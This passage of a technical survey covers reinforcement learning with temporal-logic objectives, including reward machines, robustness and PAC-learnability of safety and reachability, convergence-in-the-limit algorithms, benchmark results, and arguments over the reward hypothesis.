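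To get close to this with finite memory, the reward machine stores one extra bit. While the bit is 0, the agent receives the second reward as usual, and at each step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, the machine subtracts a constant from every reward, large enough that the best reward is now lower than the worst was before. An accepting transition sets the bit back to 0 and ends the deduction. The agent can therefore spend most of its time on the second reward, but about every 1/β steps it has to make progress on the objective. Penalised resets of both the automaton and the bit keep the product communicating.

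For every margin ε, if β is small enough and the reset penalty is large enough for that β, every optimal memoryless policy on this product maximizes the satisfaction probability and has a second average within ε of the best possible. If the agent keeps following such a policy while β shrinks towards 0 over time, it also achieves the best possible second average, but it needs unlimited memory to track β.

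In seven case studies with products of 8 to 896 states, the learned policies satisfied the objective with probability 1, and each took less than two seconds to learn. In one case, with two states, the second average was 0.999, and the optimum was 1. In the other six, the optimum was 0, and the measured averages were between −0.1 and 0.004.

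## Which criteria can be learned from samples

An agent that doesn't know its environment's transition probabilities has to learn from samples, and whether finitely many samples are enough to find a near-optimal policy depends on the criterion. They are enough for discounted reward, because a small change in the transition probabilities changes discounted values only slightly. The same continuity prevents discounted reward from expressing recurrence and persistence.

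### Small errors and fixed sample sizes

After trying an action 1,000 times, an agent knows the probabilities of its outcomes only approximately. Alur and colleagues call two MDPs δ-close if they have the same states, actions, initial state and labels, and each transition probability differs by at most δ. An objective is robust if, for every MDP M and every margin ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any policy optimal in an MDP δ-close to M is within ε of the optimum in M. If the objective is robust, an agent with a good enough estimate of the transition probabilities can plan as if the estimate were correct.

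Robustness does not determine how many samples the agent needs. A learning algorithm is PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, for every accuracy ε and failure probability η, one can calculate in advance a number N of samples after which the algorithm outputs, with probability at least 1 − η, a policy within ε of the optimum. N may depend on ε, η, the objective and the numbers of states and actions, but not on P. Alur and colleagues use a variant in which the algorithm keeps outputting policies, and at most N of them may be more than ε below the optimum.

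Discounted reward is robust and has PAC algorithms. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and follow the same policy in two δ-close MDPs with n states. We can generate the two runs together so that, as long as they have agreed, they separate at the next step with probability at most nδ/2. The rewards at step t can differ only if the runs have separated within t + 1 steps, which has probability at most (t + 1)nδ/2. Over all steps, the two values therefore differ by at most

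(nδ/2)(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = nδ/(2(1 − γ)²).

An agent that plans with the wrong MDP may overrate its chosen policy by this amount and underrate the best one by the same amount, so the value of its policy is at most nδ/(1 − γ)² below the optimum. With ten states and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.00001 in every probability lowers the value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Alur and colleagues cite for the robustness of discounted reward.

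This gives a simple PAC algorithm, in which the agent samples every action in every state until its estimates are probably accurate enough, then plans with them. The bound does not depend on P, so the designer can calculate the number of samples beforehand. The best methods take on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per state-action pair, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about a million at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. This figure, which Wagner and colleagues list, assumes a generative model, a simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state.

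### A tiny error that reverses the best policy

Safety is not robust. Suppose a robot must never enter a hazard. It starts on a ledge, where it can stay or jump. Staying keeps it on the ledge with probability p₁ and otherwise drops it into the hazard. Jumping lands it in the hazard with probability p₂ and otherwise on a platform where it is safe forever.

If p₁ and p₂ are both 1, a robot that always stays is safe with probability 1, and a robot that jumps is safe with probability 0. If both probabilities are instead 1 − δ, a robot that always stays will almost surely fall eventually, so the best policy is to jump at once, which succeeds with probability δ. Alur and colleagues use such a reversal, which occurs for every δ above 0, to prove that safety is not robust. A robot that estimates both probabilities at 0.999999, when they are really 1, will therefore choose to jump and will certainly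 fail.

A discounted reward of 1 for each step that begins outside the hazard does not cause this reversal. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and jumping 1 if both probabilities are 1. If they are 0.999, staying is worth about 91 and jumping about 1.1. The agent stays in both cases, so a small estimation error does not change its choice. But it also stays when the risk of falling is real and staying almost surely fails.

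Limit-average and total reward are not robust either. Both can express safety through reward machines whose expected reward equals the probability of safety, up to a constant, so the same reversal occurs under both.

### No robust reduction to discounted reward

Some earlier constructions changed the environment, for instance by stopping runs at random. Alur and colleagues call such a construction a stepwise reduction if a program can simulate each step of the new environment using at most one step of the original, and the program's own choices don't depend on the transition probabilities P. The reduction is robust if, for every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of the optimal reward translates into a policy within ε of the optimum for the objective.

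They prove that safety has no robust stepwise reduction to discounted reward. Suppose there were one, and apply it to the robot on the ledge:

1. The program does not know P, so it makes the same changes and gives the same rewards whether p₁ and p₂ are 1 or 1 − δ. Since it takes at most one original step at a time, the two modified environments are also δ-close.
2. Take a policy that is reward-optimal in the modified environment for 1 − δ. Because discounted reward is robust, this policy is within ε′ of the reward optimum in the modified environment for 1, if δ is small enough.
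3. Because the reduction is robust, the translated policy is within ε of the best safety probability in the original environment for 1. That probability is 1.
4. A robust reduction also preserves exact optimality, so the translated policy is optimal at 1 − δ. It therefore jumps, and its safety probability in the environment for 1 is 0.

This is a contradiction for every ε below 1. The proof extends to programs that take any bounded number of original steps per simulated step. Alur and colleagues left the unbounded case open, but a single simulated step could then take arbitrarily long.

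The translation from ω-regular objectives to limit-average reward is robust in this sense. There is no contradiction, because limit-average reward is not a robust objective and the second step of the proof therefore fails. But the difficulty remains when the agent has to learn from that reward.

### No PAC algorithm for safety

Suppose that the robot can stay on one ledge forever or move to a second ledge, from which it cannot return. In environment 1, the first ledge is safe, and on the second the robot falls with probability δ at each step. In environment 2, the risks are reversed. A policy that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε in environment 1 must stay on the first ledge forever with at least that probability. In environment 2, the same policy falls with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the optimum in both environments.

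Suppose a PAC algorithm guarantees, with 90% confidence, that at most a million of its policies are worse than this. We let it output 2,000,001 policies, taking at most one step for each, and set δ to 5 × 10⁻⁸. In either environment, the algorithm then observes no fall with probability at least 0.9. With probability at least 0.8, it observes no fall and more than half of its policies are good for that environment.

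But until the robot falls, both environments look exactly like a third one in which both ledges are safe. So in the third environment, there would have to be a probability of at least 0.8 that more than half of the policies are good for environment 1, and a probability of at least 0.8 that more than half are good for environment 2. These two events exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6. The argument works for any number in place of a million, because we choose δ after fixing that number.

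Alur and colleagues point out that a similar proof works for reachability. A PAC algorithm for limit-average reward would give one for safety. Since safety has no PAC algorithm, limit-average reward has none either. The same applies to total reward.

### Only a fixed deadline makes an LTL objective PAC-learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the objective is satisfied. Other LTL objectives are not PAC-learnable even with a generative model.

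Their basic example is "eventually h". In state g, one action leads to h with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. It does not know which action is which, so until it has seen a transition out of g, it can only guess. In at least one of the two possible environments, it then goes wrong at least half the time. It sees no transition out of g in N samples with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the total failure probability at or below η, it therefore needs

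N ≥ ln(2η)/ln(1 − p).

For η = 0.1, this means at least 16 samples at p = 0.1, 161 at p = 0.01 and 1,609 at p = 0.001. No N is enough for every p.

Yang and colleagues build a similar pair of environments for every LTL objective that is not finitary, using a loop that the agent may or may not leave, like the one in the proof that discounted reward can express only finitary objectives. The LTL objectives that discounted reward can express without knowledge of P are therefore exactly the PAC-learnable ones.

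In 2021, Yang and colleagues tested the methods of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues on "eventually h", with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the optimum rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased. But raising this probability to 0.9 took more samples when p was smaller.

### From deadlines to continuous scores

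In 2023, Yang and colleagues extended the positive half of this result to objectives that give each run a numerical score. They prove that every objective with a uniformly continuous score is PAC-learnable. The agent chooses H so that the first H steps determine the score to within ε/3, then learns a simplified objective that depends only on those steps. This is a reward problem with a fixed end, for which PAC algorithms exist. A policy within ε/3 of the optimum for the simplified objective is within ε of the optimum for the original. For discounted reward with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, H = 459 is enough for ε = 3.

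The theorem guarantees only that the number of samples is finite. The proof treats every possible history of H steps as a separate state. With three states and two actions, there are about 10³⁵⁷ histories of 459 steps. For a discounted reward machine, the agent can avoid treating each history as a state by working with the product MDP.

A designer can show that an objective meets the condition by writing a program that reads a run and calculates its score to any requested accuracy. Yang and colleagues call such an objective computable, and prove that its score is uniformly continuous and that another program can calculate a suitable H. They apply the result to discounted reward machines, to GLTL, and to the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. An agent can therefore learn the two-discount objective with a PAC guarantee if γ₁ and γ₂ are fixed. But the learned policy may be wrong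 for the LTL formula, because the required discount factors depend on P. Yang and colleagues also show that the condition is not necessary, by giving a PAC-learnable objective that does not meet it.

### Learning in the limit

A little knowledge of P can make PAC learning possible. For example, an agent may know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If some action can lead out of a set of states, the probability that the agent tries it 688 times without leaving is below 0.001. The agent can therefore treat the set as closed once it has tried each action that many times in each state of the set without leaving.

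Without such knowledge, an agent can still learn in the limit, which means that the success probabilities of the policies it outputs converge to the optimum with probability 1. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm does this for all of LTL. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* provides one. The agent translates the objective into a limit-average reward machine and solves a series of discounted problems on the product. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

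- discount factor 1 − 1/k,
- accuracy 1/k,
- failure probability 1/k².

The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is finite, and almost surely only finitely many rounds fail. In every other round k, the returned policy's discounted value is within 1/k of the best. If a policy's long-run average is 0.01 below the best and early rewards favour it by at most 50, then its discounted value is at least 0.01k − 50 below the best, since 1/(1 − γ) is k. From round 5,001 on, this gap exceeds the permitted error of 1/k, so the PAC algorithm can return that policy only in a failed round.

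The product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so after some round k₀ every successful round returns an average-optimal one. If randomised policies were allowed, successful rounds might never return an exactly optimal one, because the returned policies could keep choosing a bad action with smaller probability each round.

The agent cannot tell when it has reached k₀, because k₀ depends on the gap between the best average and the next best, and therefore on P. In general, no agent can reliably signal that it has reached k₀. If neither of the two ledges ever dropped the robot, the agent would have to give the signal after some finite time. If one ledge instead dropped the robot very rarely, the agent would probably have seen the same observations by then and would announce the same policy, which is wrong for at least one of the two environments.

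Later rounds also require many samples. With the best sample bounds for discounted reward, round k takes on the order of k⁵ samples per state and action, or roughly ten billion in round 100. The agent can draw somewhat fewer new samples by reusing those from earlier rounds.

### Learning reachability without a discount factor

Palasamudram and colleagues apply the idea of improving guesses directly to reachability. The same approach works for other ω-regular objectives by reducing them to reaching W, the set of states from which success is certain. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, and aims for an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. It simulates runs, estimates the transition probabilities, and computes lower and upper bounds on the best success probability. It counts any probability not covered by the estimates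 as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound.

Once 2⁻ᵏ is below the smallest positive transition probability, each stage has a PAC guarantee. Once it is also below the gap between the best deterministic memoryless policy and the next best, a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the optimum must be optimal. Since the failure probabilities have a finite sum, only optimal policies appear after some stage. The earlier limit-average theorem also guarantees exactly optimal policies from some round on, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe the result as convergence in value only.

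For rational transition probabilities, the gap is at least (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|), where D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one state and action. With ten states, two actions and D = 10, this bound is about 10⁻⁵⁸, so it guarantees optimal policies only from about stage 193 on.

In practice, good policies appeared much earlier. Palasamudram and colleagues ran an adjusted version of the algorithm on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. The policies' success probabilities settled at a median of stage 2. On the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm found a good policy long before it could establish that policy's quality.

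The algorithm stores an estimate for every possible transition. Quasar, a form of Q-learning that Chang and Bansal presented in October 2026, stores only one value and one counter for each state-action pair. The value is 1 in target states and 0 in other terminal states. After each step, Quasar moves the value of the last action towards the highest value in the next state, without discounting. These updates can preserve wrong values in end components, which are sets of states where the agent can stay forever, so Chang and Bansal assume that there are none outside the terminal states. Every run then terminates almost surely.

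The proof replaces the discount factor with the time to termination. Let T(s) be the longest expected time to termination from s under any policy, and suppose the error in each state s is at most x · T(s). Each step takes one unit of time, so the average of T over the next states is at most T(s) − 1. An exact update therefore reduces the error bound to x(T(s) − 1). If the largest T is 100, the errors relative to T shrink by at least 1% per round of exact updates, as they would with γ = 0.99. Quasar does not require T as an input. With suitable step sizes and continued exploration, its values converge almost surely, and the policy that always takes the highest-valued action is eventually optimal.

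Chang and Bansal compared Quasar with the staged algorithm on the same nine benchmarks, using five random seeds and a limit of 36 hours. For six of the benchmarks, the table gives the median number of samples each method took to bring the error in the initial state's value below 0.01 and keep it there. This version of Quasar stores each run and updates the values backwards from the end of the run.

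| Benchmark | States | Best success probability | Quasar, backward updates | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 27,766 | 1 | 7 | 930 million |
| firewire | 623 | 1 | 215 | not within 36 hours |
| pacman | 498 | 0.551 | 10,000 | not within 36 hours |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.5 | 10 million | not within 36 hours |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00002 | 1 | not within 36 hours |

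Little can be inferred about learning in general from the smallest numbers. When the best probability is 1, a single successful run can carry the correct value back to the start, because the first update of each action copies the next state's value. Without backward updates, Quasar still had an error of 1 on *firewire* after 280 million samples. On *zeroconf*, the initial estimate of 0 is already almost correct.

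The comparison also measures the accuracy of value estimates rather than the quality of policies. For the staged algorithm, Chang and Bansal used the midpoint between its two bounds, which can be far from the true value even when the policy is already optimal. *pacman*, *csma* and *zeroconf* violate Quasar's assumption, so Chang and Bansal first merged each maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) into a single state. An agent in an unknown environment would have to find these components itself, which Chang and Bansal name as the next problem to solve.

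### What recurrence adds to the cost

Wagner and colleagues calculate how many samples it takes to discover end components. They study constrained recurrence, where an agent maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to visiting another set infinitely often with at least a given probability. For example, a robot may have to serve customers as reliably as possible while returning to its charger infinitely often with probability at least 0.9.

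The algorithm samples every action in every state and identifies the maximal end components from the transitions it observes. It merges each component into a single state with an extra action, "stay forever", whose result depends on whether the component shares states with neither, only one or both of the two sets. The remaining problem is constrained reachability, which the algorithm solves as an average-reward problem.

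The guarantee requires two bounds on the environment. The first, B, is an upper bound on the expected time before a run enters the states it will keep revisiting, from any state and under any deterministic memoryless policy. The second, p, is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities inside maximal end components. The table compares the number of samples per state and action for an agent with a generative model, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. H bounds how much early rewards can vary before the long-run average dominates.

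| Objective | Samples | Bounds on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | none |
| Limit-average reward | (B + H)/ε² | B and H |
| Reachability | B/ε² | B |
| Recurrence | 1/p + B/ε² | B and p |

Wagner and colleagues prove that the term 1/p is unavoidable even without a constraint. In their earlier example, the best probability of recurrence rises from 1/2 to 1 as soon as β, the chance of reaching the second target per attempt, exceeds 0. Runs settle within two steps on average for every β, so B can stay at 2. But an agent has to find out whether β is 0, which takes on the order of 1/β samples when β is small.

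If B and p are unknown, the agent can again use guesses that improve as it collects samples. With N samples per state and action, it sets B to N^(1/4) and ε to N^(−1/4). Wagner and colleagues prove that the resulting policies almost surely converge to the optimum. These results are theoretical, and the guesses improve slowly. In an environment where runs take 1,000 steps on average to settle, the guess for B is too low until N reaches 10¹².

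## What the results show about the reward hypothesis

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising, in expectation, "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where "scalar" means a single number at each step. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

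"Cumulative sum" can be read in several ways. Taken literally, it means total reward, but researchers more often use discounted sums, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also includes long-run averages. Sutton's sentence does not specify whether the reward may have memory, or whether the designer knows the transition probabilities P. Whether the hypothesis holds for ω-regular objectives depends on these choices. In the table, "yes" means that for every such objective there is a reward whose optimal policies all maximise the probability of satisfying it.

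| Reading of the hypothesis | Every ω-regular objective? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ fixed, P unknown | No | Only objectives with a fixed deadline work, however much memory the reward has |
| Discounted, γ chosen after P is known | Yes, if the reward can track an automaton | The required γ may be extremely close to 1 |
| Limit average, memoryless reward | No, even if P is known | "Exactly one visit" fails |
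| Limit average, label-only machine | No | Reachability and safety work, recurrence and persistence do not |
| Limit average, machine built on the environment's states and actions | Yes, even if P is unknown | The number of machine states grows exponentially with the number of conceivable transitions |
| Plain sum, machine built on the environment's states and actions | Yes, even if P is unknown | The machine has the same states but pays differently |

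The last row follows from the limit-average construction in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. At each step, the machine in that construction gives a reward of 0 or 1, depending only on the current state of the environment and the machine. Suppose a designer instead gives the change in this reward: 1 when it rises from 0 to 1, −1 when it falls back, and 0 otherwise. The running total then always equals the original reward for the current state. That reward can change only a few times between discoveries of new transitions, and there are finitely many transitions to discover, so it eventually stays at 0 or 1. The final total therefore equals the long-run average of the original reward. For example, a robot on the worn charger gets 1 once the charger looks reliable and −1 when the charger breaks.

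### The case that the hypothesis is false

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies three kinds of task that scalar, Markovian rewards mostly cannot express. Such a reward is a single number that depends only on the current transition. An earlier version of the paper was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*.

Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, say a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all memoryless policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training usually finds. They also consider a weaker definition, in which the task is a single deterministic memoryless policy and the reward only has to make that policy optimal. Every such task can be expressed with an ordinary reward function, a result they regard as trivial.

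The first kind of task has several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if an ordinary reward function reproduces the desired ranking of policies, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. This rules out most other ways of combining them. Suppose a designer judges each policy by its worse score on two objectives, and three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The designer prefers the balanced policy, (4, 4). With positive weights v and w, that policy scores 4(v + w), while the other two score 10v and 10w. The higher of these is at least 5(v + w), so no such weighted sum ranks the balanced policy first. An ordinary reward function also can't express strict priorities or minimum thresholds, except in degenerate cases.

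Risk-averse tasks are the second kind. A designer may prefer a guaranteed score of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher expectation, 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the original score, so that each further gain counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that for γ of at least 0.5, if two ordinary rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one score is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. No ordinary reward can therefore produce the logarithm of another's score. Whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has already earned, and an ordinary reward function cannot depend on that amount.

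The third kind, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could do. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". LTL cannot state this either, because an LTL formula describes only what happens in a run, and the agent need not return. An ordinary reward can express a modal task for any one transition function, but no single reward works for all of them unless the task's dependence on the transition function does not affect the ranking. The designer would have to list by hand the states from which the agent can return. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to pursue tasks in unknown environments.

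The strongest objection to their argument is that it requires the whole ranking of policies to match and does not let the reward depend on history. The reachability theorem of Alur and colleagues makes neither assumption. It shows that if γ is fixed and P is unknown, discounted reward cannot express reachability, even when only the best policies have to match and the reward can use the entire history. On that reading, the hypothesis is false even for an ordinary task such as reaching a charger.

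### More memory or a different criterion

Sutton's statement of the hypothesis does not require the reward to be Markovian, so a defender can enlarge the state on which the reward depends. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with a risk-averse agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. An ordinary reward function cannot make this the only optimal behaviour, because the right choice depends on the first reward, but a reward function can do so if the state also records that first reward.

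A defender of the reward hypothesis can also change the criterion to limit-average reward. When the transition probabilities P are unknown, neither this change nor adding a machine that records the environment's transitions is enough by itself to express temporal objectives, but the two together are.

Such a reward is a simple signal in the sense that the agent receives only 0 or 1. The program that computes it is also fairly simple. In the corridor with the three-state counter, it can store the machine's state in 57 bits and find the accepting components by searching the recorded transitions. Learning from the reward is difficult, however, because those 57 bits allow about 10¹⁷ machine states.

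Skalse and Abate's complaint about detailed knowledge of the environment applies only partly. The designer needs the list of states, actions and labels, but not a model of how the environment behaves, because the reward machine learns the possible transitions during the run. However, the designer states the goal in the automaton rather than in the reward, and the reward machine works out from the run whether the agent seems to be achieving it. This supports the hypothesis as a claim that a suitable reward signal exists, but not as advice to describe goals by choosing a number for each transition.

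The reward hypothesis is too easy to defend if the reward can use unlimited memory. Bowling and colleagues note that if a goal gives each history a utility, the designer can always set the reward at each step to the change in utility. These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may then depend on everything that has happened so far, and a bounded agent or designer may be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when a Markovian reward is enough.

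### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues state conditions on preferences under which the reward hypothesis holds, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright. In their framework, a history is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and an action. A goal is a preference between probability distributions over these histories, defined without reference to the environment.

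Four of the conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to characterise rational choice under risk. The fifth is new. In plain words:

- **Completeness.** For any two distributions, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If the designer mixes A and B with the same third option in the same proportion, the preference between them stays the same.
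- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms hold exactly when there is a utility u such that the designer prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. The fifth then becomes

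u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

If γ(t) is 1, the designer does not mind which of two equally likely histories the transition delays.

The reward follows from this equation in one step. Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and define the reward r(t) as the utility of t alone. Then

u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Bowling and colleagues prove that the utility of a history can be written as a sum of Markovian rewards, with a discount that may differ between transitions, exactly when all five axioms hold.

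Reachability passes this test. Let the utility of a history be 1 if it contains b and 0 otherwise. A transition with b has reward 1 and discount 0, because later events can't change the utility. Any other transition has reward 0 and discount 1. Safety works the same way, with a reward of −1 at the first failure. This is consistent with the theorem of Alur and colleagues, which requires every discount factor to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

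"Exactly one visit to b" violates the fifth axiom. A history with one visit is better than a history with none, but adding another visit to the start of both reverses the order, so the factor γ would have to be −1. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, so the designer can add a visit counter to the observations. With the count recorded, a second visit is a different transition from the first, and the reward can treat them differently. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives sets of acceptable policies for which no suitable reward exists. This is a separate limitation because it concerns which policies are acceptable rather than which runs are.

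For policies that never stop, Bowling and colleagues count one as at least as good as another if its distribution over histories of length n is at least as good for every n beyond some point. With a Markovian reward, this means that its expected sum over the first n steps is at least as high for every n beyond some point.

This rule admits average reward if every γ(t) is 1. Suppose one policy earns 0.5 per step, while another earns 0.4 per step after a head start of 100. After 1,000 steps, the first policy moves ahead and stays ahead. In general, a policy with a higher average eventually has the higher sum, even if both sums grow to infinity. If the averages are equal, a lasting difference in the sums breaks the tie, so the ranking is finer than the one under limit-average reward. Some policies are also incomparable. If one policy's expected sums alternate between 1 and 0 while another's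 stay at 0.5, neither stays ahead, although the preference between histories is complete.

### Where recurrence fails

Recurrence, the objective that b holds infinitely often, seems to be a rational goal by these axioms. If an infinite run has utility 1 when it meets this objective and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected utility is the probability that its run meets the objective. Maximising that probability is then ordinary expected-utility maximisation, so the first four axioms hold for distributions over infinite runs. The fifth also holds, with γ(t) = 1 for every transition t, because adding a transition to the front of a run doesn't change whether b occurs infinitely often.

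But r(t) is then 0 for every t. The equation reduces to "the utility of the run equals the utility of the run without its first step", which is true but gives the agent no guidance. For a finite history, we can apply the equation repeatedly until we reach the empty history, whose utility is 0, so the rewards add up to the utility. An infinite run has no last step, so with γ equal to 1 and every reward 0, all the utility stays in the remaining part of the run, however many steps we remove.

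Recurrence violates the assumption underlying the five axioms, that goals are preferences over finite histories, but none of the axioms themselves. It requires b to hold infinitely often, and no finite history determines whether b will, so the designer has no finite history to assign the utility to.

No transitive preference over finite histories, combined with the rule for comparing policies, can rank all policies by their probability of recurrence. This is true even in a deterministic environment with two states, one labelled b, where the agent can freely move or stay.

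1. "Always b" must rank strictly above "never b". At infinitely many lengths, its history must therefore be strictly better.
2. A policy that visits b only finitely often must tie with "never b". From some length on, their histories must be equally good.
3. Now let the agent visit b once and then stay away until two things are true at the same length: its own history is exactly as good as that of "never b", and the history of "always b" is strictly better. By the first two steps, such a length must come. The agent then visits b again, and repeats this forever.
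4. This policy visits b infinitely often, so it must tie with "always b", and their histories must be equally good from some length on. But at infinitely many lengths its history is strictly worse.

This is a contradiction, and weakening independence, continuity or temporal indifference would not remove it, because the proof uses none of those axioms. It comes from building policy preferences from finite histories. Bowling and colleagues describe their comparison rule as only one simple way of handling infinite sequences, and cite two alternatives.

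The argument shows only that the full ranking of policies cannot match. To match only the best policies, the designer can include the state of the environment-built machine in the observations and set every discount to 1. If some policy is at least as good as every other under the comparison rule, it has the highest average reward, so it maximises the satisfaction probability.

A defender of the hypothesis can also reject recurrence as a goal, because no robot runs forever. The goal "return to the charger at least once in every 100 steps, for the next 10,000 steps" is a preference over finite histories, and a discounted reward machine can express it. This reply is reasonable for a robot with a known service life. But a designer who uses "infinitely often" to avoid choosing a deadline would have to choose one.

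### Goals that need more than one number

The continuity axiom requires the designer to accept some exchange rate between any two concerns. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study preferences that need not satisfy it. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that any preference satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence has a utility that is a list of numbers. To compare two lists, one looks at the first number and moves to the next only to break a tie, as in a dictionary. This order is called lexicographic.

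For example, suppose a designer considers one outcome so unsafe that no benefit can make up for any added chance of it. The designer also prefers safe outcome A to safe outcome B. The designer then prefers B to any mixture of A and the unsafe outcome, even if the chance of the unsafe outcome is one in a billion. If that chance is zero, the designer prefers A. Continuity fails because no probability makes the designer indifferent between the mixture and B.

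Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough for this case: the probability of staying safe minus 1, and the expected utility from safe outcomes. They also show how to calculate the second number step by step. If the agent earns a reward of 10 now and will stay safe afterwards with probability 0.9, the reward adds 9 to the second number, because an unsafe outcome cancels everything the agent has earned.

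Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Suppose one policy is safe with probability 0.999 and earns nothing, while another is safe with probability 0.998 and earns 100 on average. A penalty for the unsafe outcome ranks the safer policy higher if it exceeds 100/0.001, or 100,000. If the probabilities of safety differ by only a millionth, the penalty must exceed 100 million. As with γ and ζ, a suitable value exists for any finite set of policies, but it depends on probabilities that the designer may not know.

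They also prove that a lexicographic problem has a single memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. The theorem assumes the agent discounts every number in the list, but their safety-first rule uses a factor of exactly 1 for safety. Lowering this factor would bring back the weakness of discounted safety, even with safety as the first priority. At 0.99, a certain disaster at step 1,000 would count about 0.00004 times as much as one now, so the agent would prefer it to a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster now.

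Lexicographic rewards don't solve the problem with recurrence either, because Shakerinava and colleagues also start from preferences over finite sequences, and recurrence doesn't violate continuity.

Some goals violate independence as well. Recall the robot that should serve its customers as reliably as possible while returning to its charger infinitely often with probability at least 0.9. Suppose it chooses once between two routes:

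- Route B serves the customers with probability 1 but satisfies recurrence with probability only 0.8.
- Route C never serves the customers but satisfies recurrence with probability 1.

Route C is better than route B because B breaks the constraint. But an even mixture of B and C satisfies recurrence with probability 0.9 and serves the customers half the time, so it is better than C. Independence would require the mixture to be worse than C. No reward machine can express this goal under discounted or limit-average reward, even if the designer knows P. A finite environment always has a reward-optimal policy that never randomises, but here neither route is best by itself.

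Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that living organisms have goals of this constrained kind, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. They also reject completeness, on the grounds that there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are the better result of evolution. Their point about constraints is more convincing, because an animal has to balance food against risk but never has to rank species.

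### How the same rewards can mean different things

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. A rule must first combine rewards across time and possible outcomes into a value for each policy, and the meaning of the rewards is the ranking of policies by that value.

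When each visit to b earns a reward of 1, the ranking of runs can depend on the criterion. Under discounting with γ = 0.99, as explained earlier, a run that visits b at each of the first 100 steps and then never again scores far more than a run that visits b at every hundredth step forever. Limit-average reward reverses the order, giving the first run 0 and the second 0.01. On this account, whether reward can express recurrence depends on which criterion is used.

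Abel and Ho also compare languages for expressing goals. In their table, average reward and temporal logic are both more expressive than Markov reward. But Subramani and colleagues found that ordinary average reward and ordinary discounted reward can each produce rankings that the other cannot, so the table's claim about average reward needs qualification.

Changing a reward function can leave the objective it expresses unchanged. Abel and Ho's example is potential-based reward shaping, which gives an agent intermediate encouragement. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over n steps, these additions sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Under discounting, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, so every policy's score changes by the same constant, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

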